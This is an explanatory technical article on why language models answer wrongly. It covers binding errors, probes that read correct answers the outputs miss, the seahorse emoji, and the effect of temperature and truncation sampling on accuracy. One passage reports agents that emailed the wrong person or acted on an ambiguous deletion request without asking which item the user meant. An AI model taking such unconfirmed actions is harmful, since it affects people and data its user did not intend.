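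Larger models tended to favour stored answers more, partly because small models often have no stored answer. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, for example, could not name the author of any book in the test. Post-training had no consistent effect. It made the standard instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models 41 points more likely on average to give the true capital, and the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely. In all the model families, the logit lens separated the two answers clearly only in the second half of the network, similar to the timing Lepori and colleagues found.

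### Attaching an attribute to the wrong thing

A model can also misread a prompt that mentions several people or objects. It has to bind each attribute to the right one, and it can get every name and attribute right but pair them wrongly. Such errors have practical consequences for agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) found that no model chose a wrong tool, but models from every family tested sometimes applied the right tool to the wrong target. For example, they emailed the wrong Alex, or moved an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch itself. Some requests were ambiguous, such as one to delete an old launch plan when several existed. In those cases, the model's mistake was acting without asking which one the user meant, rather than misreading the prompt.

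In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) removed both the ambiguity and the influence of stored knowledge. Each prompt contains eight nouns paired with action words, then 64 random tokens, then a question about one noun's task. They drew new pairs at random for every prompt, so no association from the training text could reveal the answer.

Of 16 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, only two did well. Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 94.3%. The other 14 made between 63 and 178 errors in 200 trials. Picking one of the eight listed actions at random would produce about 175. Models also made errors when the test was repeated with four pairs and no random tokens, which normal prompts rarely contain.

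A model can therefore get a clear prompt wrong even without strong associations in the training text. These errors are not all misreadings, because a probe could sometimes recover the correct pair from the model's internal vectors when the model's answer was wrong.

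## Why does a model write a wrong answer when its internal state holds the right one?

When Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe recovered the right pair, encoding had preserved the information, but that information did not determine the model's answer. This can happen because each choice between tokens depends on very little of the last vector.

### What the readout ignores

The readout is a linear function of the last vector, as nostalgebraist notes in *interpreting GPT*. For two tokens a and b, with h for that vector after rescaling and w for the tokens' columns in the unembedding matrix, the difference in logits is

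zₐ − z_b = h · (wₐ − w_b)

Only the part of h that lies along wₐ − w_b affects which of the two tokens scores higher. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, h has 3,584 entries. The model's choice between "yes" and "no" depends on one direction, so h can change along the 3,583 perpendicular directions without affecting that choice.

Suppose h has two entries and wₐ − w_b = (1, 0), where a is "yes" and b is "no". A true statement gives h = (2, 5) and a false one gives h = (2, −5). A probe can separate them perfectly using the second entry, but the difference in logits is 2 in both cases, so the model answers "yes" to both.

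Now suppose the true statement produces logits of (3, 0) for "yes" and "no", and the false one produces (2, 0). These logits reflect the truth, since "yes" leads by 3 for the true statement and by 2 for the false one. The model still answers "yes" to both because both differences are above zero. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell this case from the previous one, but a different cut-off would fix only this one.

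The readout also can't use information that stays at an earlier token and never reaches the last vector.

### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, users noticed that chatbots reacted strangely to requests for a seahorse emoji. A model might print a fish, correct itself, print a horse and go on like this for many lines. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, has no seahorse emoji. The researcher Theia Vogel used the logit lens to explain the behaviour in a post called *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*

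*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that Vogel found the late layers build a vector that works like "seahorse + emoji". Brian Huang, quoted in the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, compares this to word2vec, an older method of representing words in which adding two vectors can combine their meanings. The readout then compares the combined vector with existing tokens.

A made-up example with three entries, for "emoji", "horse" and "sea", shows what follows. Let the last vector be (3, 2, 2.5):

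| Token | Column | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 5.5 | 50.6% |
| Horse emoji | (1, 1, 0) | 5.0 | 30.7% |
| The word "seahorse" | (0, 1, 1) | 4.5 | 18.6% |

A seahorse emoji with the column (1, 1, 1) would have a logit of 7.5 and take 79% of the probability, leaving the fish with 11%. Without it, softmax divides all the probability among the other tokens, and the fish gets 51%. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the probabilities give no sign that even the best match is a poor one. (The example simplifies one thing. Many vocabularies are built up from bytes, and a model may write an emoji as several tokens. What it lacks is any sequence of tokens that stands for a seahorse.)

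Once the model writes a fish emoji, that emoji becomes part of its input. The next layers represent it as a fish, which makes a correction likely, but another attempt also fails because the requested emoji doesn't exist. Spicker reports that models almost never respond that it doesn't exist.

Spicker distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, arguing that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output vocabulary falls short. That seems only half right, because a model that tries to print the seahorse emoji is also treating it as real, which is a factual error. Vogel, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, suggested that the error arises either because many people whose writing is in the training data believe the emoji exists, or because models, and perhaps people too, generalise from all the other sea animals in Unicode. The belief has some basis, since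 *Long time no sea* (2026) traced a seahorse to the built-in symbols of a 1988 Japanese word processor, though it is missing from Unicode and the early mobile phone emoji sets.

The right answer is that there is no such emoji, but the late layers apparently don't represent that. The readout turns a sensible combination into the wrong symbol, but the mistake starts earlier. Questions that have an answer the model can write provide better evidence of a gap between its internal state and its output.

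### Right answers that do not come out

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the vectors at the tokens containing a model's exact answer, and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap on factual questions. They scored candidate answers from the model's internal vectors and from the probabilities it gave to the answers' tokens. The internal scores indicated 40% more knowledge in relative terms. For example, if the token probabilities gave a score of 0.50, the internal vectors would give 0.70.

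Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, reported a larger gap in medicine. They gave 400 patient descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged that 144 of these involved a hazard, and the model flagged 65 of the 144 (45.1%) in its replies. But a linear probe on the model's vectors separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and describe a gap of 53 percentage points. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the share of hazards caught also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. A model could rank every case perfectly and still catch only 45% of hazards if it gave warnings too sparingly. The replies correctly cleared 84.4% of the harmless cases, and a yes-or-no signal with these two rates has an AUROC of

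(0.451 + 0.844) / 2 ≈ 0.65

The like-for-like comparison is therefore 0.98 against 0.65, which is still a large gap.

The probe may succeed partly by detecting features of the text that are unrelated to medicine. A physician wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 of them contained a hazard. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme, and only 12 of them contained one. A classifier that recognised only whether a case was written for the study would have an AUROC of 0.83. The probe already scored 0.954 at layer 3 of 28, which also suggests that fairly superficial features of the text account for much of its success. A score from the physician-written cases alone would be better evidence that the vectors represent danger.

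The replies may also look worse than they were. The team searched them for keywords that signal an emergency or urgency, so advice to get help soon could count as a miss if it used other words. For the baseline, the model sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so some misses could be decoding errors.

### Four failed repairs

If the vectors contain a hazard that the reply omits, changing the vectors might bring it out. Basu and colleagues tried four ways to do this. For one of them, they used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can set by hand. It had caught 35% of the hazards. These are the results, with "lost" meaning hazards that the model caught before the change and missed after it:

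| Repair | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Raising features from a sparse autoencoder (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching at layer 22 (Qwen) | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

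The hazard concepts, which should have mattered, did no better than random ones. Oddly, among the settings that fixed the hazard concepts at a chosen level, turning them off worked best.

The autoencoder had 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the top 20 changed no outcomes. This is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. The team trained theirs on 62,662 token vectors, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features, and its activations were not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active at once. Some of the 3,695 features might also reflect where a case came from, and there is no reason to expect that raising those would make the model warn anyone.

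Steering was the only repair with a clear net gain. The team took the direction from the average vector of missed hazards to the average vector of caught ones and added it to the vector at the last token. At strength 1, this corrected 5 hazards and lost 5, while a random direction corrected 7. There is no random-direction comparison at strength 10, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain there is specific to the chosen direction. If steering simply made the model more likely to raise an alarm, it would correct misses but also produce false alarms in the 256 harmless cases, which the table leaves out.

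Basu and colleagues suggest that this kind of steering has fundamental limits. Their results are consistent with that, but the probe may instead have detected information the model doesn't use to decide, or the model may have ranked cases well but had too high a threshold for raising an alarm.

### A shifted threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) directly supports the idea that the threshold is in the wrong place, though in a simpler setting. It gave models a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as a negation or a swap of two names.

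Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on its vectors had an AUROC of 0.964, even on types of argument the probe hadn't been trained on. On their own, these results suggest that the model's internal state held the right answer even when it wrote the wrong one.

Villuri and colleagues then measured the margin, their term for the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, which can be computed without a probe or access to the internal vectors. Its AUROC was 0.887, so YES tended to have a bigger lead when the conclusion was valid. But YES led in all 1,200 cases, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. As with the invented vectors (3, 0) and (2, 0), the logits reflect the truth, but the cut-off hides it because both valid and invalid conclusions fall on the YES side.

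Moving the cut-off from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The team chose the cut-off using 29 of the 30 types of argument and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. Setting the cut-off at the median margin did just as well and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
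| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle-sized one in free replies because it wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies.

The prompt largely determines where the margins fall relative to the cut-off. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the smallest model's average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to about 82%. The margins' ranking of the cases changed much less. Villuri and colleagues also varied the question's wording, the answer labels and the order of the labels across five models. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from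 the cut-off. The smallest model already favoured YES before it was trained on human preferences, so that training can't be the original cause.

Comparing the margin with the probe helps diagnose why a model's answers are no better than chance. If the margin ranks the cases well, a new cut-off will help. If only the probe ranks them well, the vectors contain information that the readout misses. If neither does, the model has probably not worked out the answer, or at least not in a form that a linear probe can find.

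### What the threshold leaves unexplained

On the logic task, the probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model and 0.008 for the largest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. However, their data show a larger gap on another task, in which an ant makes a few moves on a grid and the model has to verify its final position. The wrong positions were the right ones for other routes, so a position alone could not reveal the answer. For routes of two or three moves, the smallest model's margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a gap of almost 0.12. For longer routes, both were close to chance.

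The 4B model's vectors also retain some information about the right verdict when its answer is wrong. The model got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong, and the probe got 52 of those right. But the probe's overall accuracy was only 95.0%, against the model's 93.2%, so it must have been wrong in about 30 cases where the model was right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would remove 52 errors and introduce about 30.

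Changing the threshold also can't help when the ranking is backwards. When the team replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement, meaning the model favoured the wrong letter almost every time. It had evidently distinguished valid from invalid conclusions but swapped their letters, which resembles a binding error more than a threshold error.

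It is less clear how far the argument applies to open questions, where thousands of answers compete and there is no single cut-off to move. Gekhman and colleagues compared how well internal scores and token probabilities rank answers, so a shifted threshold can't explain their 40% gap. Token probabilities have other distortions, though. For example, a common phrase can get a higher probability than a rare one with the same meaning, and correcting for this might close some of the gap.

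Villuri and colleagues object to probes on open answers for a different reason. When they asked models to write conclusions themselves, a classifier that used ten visible features of the text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models often failed by writing obvious fragments. A probe's high score on written answers therefore needs to be compared with how well the text alone predicts correctness. The result doesn't show that Orgad and colleagues' probes relied on visible features, because the data were different.

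Even in the logic task, the probe partly measured how plausible a conclusion was on its own. With the premises removed, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible. When the alteration only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUROC dropped to 0.592 without the premises but was 0.915 with them. So the vectors did contain information about whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but this accounted for less of the signal than the headline AUROC suggests.

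### Readable but not used

A probe and the model it reads are trained separately, so the probe can find information that the model never uses. Researchers train the probe on labels for a property, and it will use any direction that separates the labelled cases. The model's later layers are trained to predict text. They may not use that direction, or may use it for something else, such as matching the tone of a reply to the topic.

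Changing the direction is a better test of whether it affects the output, but an unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores the information in that direction. The model may also have the same information at another token or in another direction.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five model variants arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for instance by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. A linear probe detected these errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in every variant, but the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether an error would make the model's final answer wrong.

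The probe is trained to give every corrupted problem a high score. If it succeeds, its scores will vary little across these problems, so they will do little to distinguish the ones in which the model recovers from the ones in which it doesn't. The signal might still be necessary for recovery, even if it is present in every corrupted problem and so doesn't predict when the model will recover.

It is also uncertain what the probe detects. At the last token, most of the signal appeared between the embeddings and the first layer, where AUROC rose by about 0.4. One layer is hardly enough to redo the arithmetic, so the probe may partly respond to something simpler, such as a number that looks too large. Goel and colleagues report that the probe still worked when trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth. This rules out a cue specific to one kind of error, but not one that several kinds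 share.

They then used the probe as an alarm during generation and compared three responses to it:

- Reprompting adds an instruction to recheck the work.
- Replacing the prior step has the model generate the previous answer again.
- Branch-and-pick samples several versions of the next step and keeps the one whose vectors look least like an error to the probe.

Reprompting and replacement made correct solutions wrong about as often as they fixed wrong ones. Branch-and-pick did better, fixing four solutions and making none wrong on Llama-3.1-8B. But four is a small number, and some of the benefit may come from drawing several samples rather than from the probe's choice among them. A control that picked a sample at random would separate these two effects.

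The models' stated confidence did not help predict their errors. When Goel and colleagues asked for a structured confidence score, the models gave only two values, and the error rates at both were indistinguishable.

### Uncertainty that does not stop an answer

When a model lacks a fact, the right response is "I don't know", and its internal state may favour that response until something else suppresses it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, a group of features that promotes declining to answer is active by default. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress this group. The name Michael Jordan activates them, so the model answers that he plays basketball. The invented name Michael Batkin does not activate them, so the model declines to answer.

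The researchers confirmed this by activating the features for familiar names during the question about Batkin, which caused the model to make up an answer. This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because it shows that the features affect whether the model responds.

The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but does not know the requested fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Recognising his name had presumably suppressed its default of declining to answer, although it could not recall one of his papers. A well-known name both suggests a plausible answer and makes the model less likely to decline. This may help explain why Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on strong associations make up a larger share of errors for popular subjects.

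Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions on which a model guesses, out of those it does not answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (late October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

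If two models each answered 60% of the questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean about 24 wrong answers per hundred questions, and a rate of 4% would mean fewer than two. The comparison is not perfectly even, since the firm ran GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. A low rate also doesn't prove that a model can identify which questions it would answer correctly, because a model that declined nearly every question, including many it could have got right, would have a low rate too.

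## How far does sampling push text away from the prompt?

A model can rank the right token first and still write a wrong one, because most systems choose each token by a random draw. The draw usually depends on a temperature setting, which makes the probabilities more or less even, and a truncation rule, which removes unlikely tokens.

### Temperature and truncation rules

Temperature, T, divides every logit before the softmax:

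pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At temperature T = 1, sampling uses the ordinary softmax. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely at T = 1 but 2.7 times at T = 2. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports that typical defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0.

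Truncation is useful because a vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens. Most of them are unsuitable at any given step and have tiny probabilities, but these can add up. Researchers call this group of tokens the tail. Four common rules cut it off in different places:

- Top-k keeps the k tokens with the highest logits.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the most likely token and stops once the probabilities add up to p.
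- Min-p keeps token i if pᵢ ≥ b · p_max, where p_max is the probability of the most likely token and b is a chosen fraction, often 0.05 or 0.1.
- Top-nσ keeps token i if zᵢ ≥ z_max − nσ, where z_max is the highest logit and σ is the standard deviation of all the logits.

The sampler then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. This doesn't change the ratio between any two of them.

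*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) introduced min-p, a sampling rule that becomes stricter when the model is more confident. In one example, the model completes a definition of a rainbow as the result of refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. It gave "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At the higher temperature, top-p still allowed "water" and "moisture", while min-p left only "light" (80.9%) and "sunlight" (19.1%).

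### A worked example

Suppose that the token faithful to the prompt has a logit of 5, a competitor that owes its score to a spurious correlation has 3, and 1,000 tail tokens have −3 each. These are their shares of the probability:

| | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful token | 94% | 68% | 30% |
| Competitor | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Tail (all 1,000 tokens) | 1% | 23% | 64% |
| Competitor, after min-p of 0.05 | 5% | 12% | 18% |

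At T = 1.3, each tail token has a probability of only about 0.06%, but there are a thousand of them, so together they are twice as likely as the faithful token.

Min-p removes the whole tail at all three temperatures. It keeps the competitor, which is 13.5% as likely as the faithful token at T = 1, well above the 5% cut-off. The competitor's share rises because it gains part of the tail's probability. Truncation therefore does not correct an encoding error. If the spurious correlation were stronger and the two logits were swapped, min-p would leave the wrong token with 88% of the probability at T = 1.

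With k = 50, top-k keeps 48 tail tokens at every temperature. With p = 0.9, top-p keeps only the faithful token at T = 0.7. At T = 1.0 the two leading tokens hold 77% of the probability, so top-p adds 562 tail tokens to reach 90%, and at T = 1.3 it adds 843. Top-nσ with n = 1 would remove even the competitor, but only because a thousand identical logits make σ unrealistically small (0.32). If σ were 2 or more, the competitor would stay.

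### Why the order of the steps matters

A system can apply the temperature before or after truncation. The order makes no difference for top-k and top-nσ, because dividing all logits by the same number keeps their ranking and scales σ by the same factor as the gaps between the logits. *Top-nσ* (2024), which introduced the top-nσ rule, calls this property temperature invariance.

Top-p and min-p depend on probabilities, which temperature changes. Taking logarithms of the min-p condition gives

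z_max − zᵢ ≤ T · ln(1/b)

With b = 0.05, min-p keeps tokens whose logits are within about 3 of the highest at T = 1 and within about 6 at T = 2. The tail tokens in the example are 8 below the highest, so min-p excludes them until T reaches about 2.7, then admits them all at once. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) also cites this dependence on temperature as a reason to avoid rules based on probabilities, and proposes cutting the list where the logits drop most steeply.

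In real models, raising the temperature can greatly increase the number of candidate tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens each rule kept while ten models wrote long texts, with temperature applied before the rule. From T = 1 to T = 2, the median rose from 2 tokens to about 90,000 with top-p at 0.9 and from 1 to 14 with min-p at 0.1, but stayed at 1 with top-nσ.

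They then chose the candidates at T = 1 and applied the temperature afterwards. With min-p, a second model's ratings of the text stayed above 4 out of 10 up to T = 3, whereas with the usual order they had dropped to about 1. High temperature evidently harms the text by admitting bad tokens, not by evening out the odds among good ones. The change helped top-p only partly, because top-p sometimes includes tokens from far into the tail even at T = 1, as in the worked example.

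### Early evidence from dialogue

The link that Ji and colleagues' survey draws between top-k sampling and hallucination comes from *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021). Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, a collection of conversations in which each reply comes with facts from a database. They took 300 replies from each of five decoding methods, and three annotators judged whether each reply was faithful to the facts, hallucinated or generic ("I don't know about that").

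| Decoding method | Hallucinated | Faithful | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 21.3% | 69.0% | 9.7% |
| Beam search | 25.7% | 68.0% | 6.3% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 31.7% | 64.7% | 3.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 33.0% | 59.9% | 7.0% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40.3% | 55.0% | 4.7% |

Top-k sampling produced almost twice as many hallucinated replies as always taking the most likely token. With 300 replies per method, the 19-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the errors were extrinsic. In a conversation about Roald Dahl, for example, the model added that he wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells.

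Dziri and colleagues concluded that more varied replies are less faithful. The stricter of the two top-p settings produced slightly more hallucinations, which doesn't fit this conclusion well, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Sampling also can't explain why 21% of replies were hallucinated when decoding involved no randomness. The training data probably contributed, as with WikiBio, because 54.8% of the human replies in OpenDialKG mention names that neither the conversation nor the supplied facts support.

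### Thirteen newer models

La Rosa's study is a broader test at temperatures closer to everyday use. It covers thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters and 232,700 graded answers. The questions came from GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options. The models had to write out their reasoning before answering. Ten of the models ran with eight decoding settings: always taking the most likely token, plain sampling, and six versions of truncation.

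Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro under plain sampling. The other seven lost at most 10. These are the results for the six fragile models and three of the robust ones, with the share of answers that ran into the length limit:

| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Cut off, T = 0.7 | Cut off, T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% | 86% |
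| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% | 43% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% | 38% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.0% | 42.7% | 27.3% | 0% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 66.0% | 58.0% | 2% | 9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% | 12% |

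In the fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or contained no recognisable answer rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share with a completed wrong answer fell or stayed level. One response began by calculating a gross profit and ended in a string of unrelated words, including "sieve Con Palette sediment conduit". La Rosa had another model label a sample of the responses without giving it their temperatures. It classed all eight of Llama-3.1-8B's cut-off responses at T = 1.3 as degenerate, meaning incoherent, and all eight at T = 0.7 as sensible reasoning that hit the length limit.

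Such a response diverges from its prompt about as far as possible, but any reader can see that it has failed, whereas "A piano" looks like an answer.

A few badly sampled tokens may be enough to cause the collapse. If one token in a thousand came from the tail, an answer of median length would have a 19% chance of containing at least one such token on GSM8K (212 tokens) and a 33% chance on MMLU-Pro (398 tokens). Each bad token then becomes part of the input and can make the next prediction less certain. Roush and colleagues likewise say that long texts fail because small sampling errors accumulate. Consistent with this, the models in La Rosa's study collapsed at lower temperatures on the task with longer answers.

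Even robust models collapse at a high enough temperature. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B lost 4 points at T = 1.3, 24 at 1.5, 70 at 1.7 and 91 at 2.0. A model's later training also affects how fragile it is. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model, but Hermes-3-8B lost half as much on MMLU-Pro.

Garbled text accounts for most of the lost accuracy, but some models also gave worse answers when they stayed coherent. La Rosa compared each model's completed sampled answers with its answers to the same questions when it always took the most likely token. For Llama-3.1-8B at T = 1.3, accuracy was 78.9% in both cases, though only 19 of its 150 sampled answers were complete. Accuracy was lower with sampling for Hermes-3-8B (47.7% against 64.0%) and Mistral-7B (25.2% against 45.9%).

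### Where truncation helps

Truncation made little difference where accuracy held up. In 96 comparisons on the six robust models tested with all the settings, truncation gained at most 3.3 points over plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1.0. The statistical upper limit on the largest true gain was 9 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

On the fragile models at T = 1.3, every truncation rule helped. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro (averaged over versions with different numerical precision) was 7% with plain sampling, 16% with top-p, 27% with top-k, 40% with min-p and 49% with top-nσ. Applying top-p before the temperature instead of after it raised accuracy from 16% to 38%. Plain sampling at T = 0.7 scored 48%, so lowering the temperature worked about as well as the best truncation rule.

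These figures have wide margins of error because each task had only 50 questions. La Rosa writes that Llama-3.1-8B was the only model to lose accuracy by T = 1.0, but in the table Hermes-3-8B falls by almost 11 points. In a rerun, Hermes-3-8B scored 42.7% at both temperatures. The MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, though a second set from 14 subjects gave similar results for the three models La Rosa tested on it. All the models are small and ran without extended reasoning. Above all, neither task measures faithfulness to a source, since a model may understand a business question and still answer it wrongly.

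### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues had claimed more for truncation. They reported that min-p improves both the quality and the variety of text, and their evidence included these accuracies for Mistral 7B:

| Test | Rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 | T = 2.0 | T = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Top-p | 29.0% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| GPQA | Min-p | 29.2% | 25.9% | 28.1% | 26.3% | 24.6% |
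| GSM8K | Top-p | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K | Min-p | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

GPQA consists of difficult science questions with four options, so guessing would score 25%. With min-p at T = 3, the model scored 24.6%, so it was still choosing an option but did no better than guessing. At the same temperature, it solved none of the word problems.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence for min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. In the original study, people had rated stories for quality and diversity, but the paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, which were a third of the total. Nguyen and colleagues later added them. Schaeffer and colleagues made twelve comparisons between min-p and the other two methods. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but after a correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better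 only for quality at T = 3 against plain sampling.

They also reran GSM8K with nine models and 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They tried the same number of settings for each sampling rule and compared the best scores. Min-p did about as well as the others.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Comparing best scores means judging each rule at its best temperature, which is presumably low, and truncation has little to remove at low temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues compared the rules at fixed temperatures because users often choose one and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may help at high temperatures but point out that all the methods do worse there. Someone who only wants accurate answers has no reason to use a high temperature.

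Newer results have narrowed the disagreement. Roush and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind min-p, tested 29 models and found that most truncation rules perform about equally well at T = 1. At T = 2, top-nσ held up better than min-p.

### Answers that depend on a source

Roush and colleagues also tested models on tasks where the answer is in the prompt. In one, they hid 16 keys with matching values in a novel and asked for each value. At T = 1, the choice of sampling rule hardly mattered, even with a text of a million tokens. At T = 1.5 and the same length, models found 75% of the values with top-nσ, 73% with min-p, 59% with top-p and 48% with plain sampling.

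The gap between the sampling rules grew with the length of the text. When the models always took the most likely token, the entropy of the answer's first token was 0.02 for texts of 8,000 tokens and 0.37 for texts of a million. This suggests that encoding and decoding combine to cause these errors. A long prompt makes the model less certain of the value, and a sampling rule that allows less likely tokens then sometimes leads it to pick wrong digits.

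A second task, LongBench v2, tests question answering on documents of up to 120,000 tokens. Top-nσ scored 39.5% at T = 1 and 38.3% at T = 1.5, while top-p dropped from 36.6% to 25.6%. This was the only benchmark in the study on which the stricter rules did better even at T = 1, so the choice of sampler may matter a little for long documents at ordinary temperatures.

Tests on shorter texts found small effects up to T = 1. *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) used similarity scores to measure how well answers stuck to a given context at temperatures from 0 to 1. Most models' scores changed by no more than 0.02, but Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one data set. Similarity scores can miss small errors, however, because an answer with one wrong name or date can still be very similar to the right one.

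*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared summaries by five models with human ones. The human summaries won on faithfulness in 68% to 74% of comparisons at model temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. Replacing detailed instructions with minimal ones raised the rate from 68% to 74%, so temperature made no more difference than the wording of the prompt. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) recommends a temperature of 0.1, but bases this on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary and would give a low score to a faithful summary in different words.

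Temperature has just as little effect on factual recall. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), four open models answered 1,094 questions at T = 0 and T = 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point.

The worked example makes temperature look more important than it usually is, because the faithful token has only 68% of the probability at T = 1. Real models usually put more of the probability on one token. Roush and colleagues found that min-p of 0.1 left a single candidate at more than half of all steps at T = 1, so sampling could change the text only at the remaining steps.

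### Do a few tokens cause most of the harm?

At some steps a different token merely changes the wording, while at others it changes the answer. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, measure the difference as sampling risk:

risk(x) = R(x) − E[R(x, v)]

Here x is the text so far and v is a randomly drawn next token. R is 1 if the model reaches the right answer by always taking the most likely token from then on, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over possible draws. A risk of 0 means the draw doesn't affect the final answer, and a risk of 1 means the draw always makes that answer wrong.

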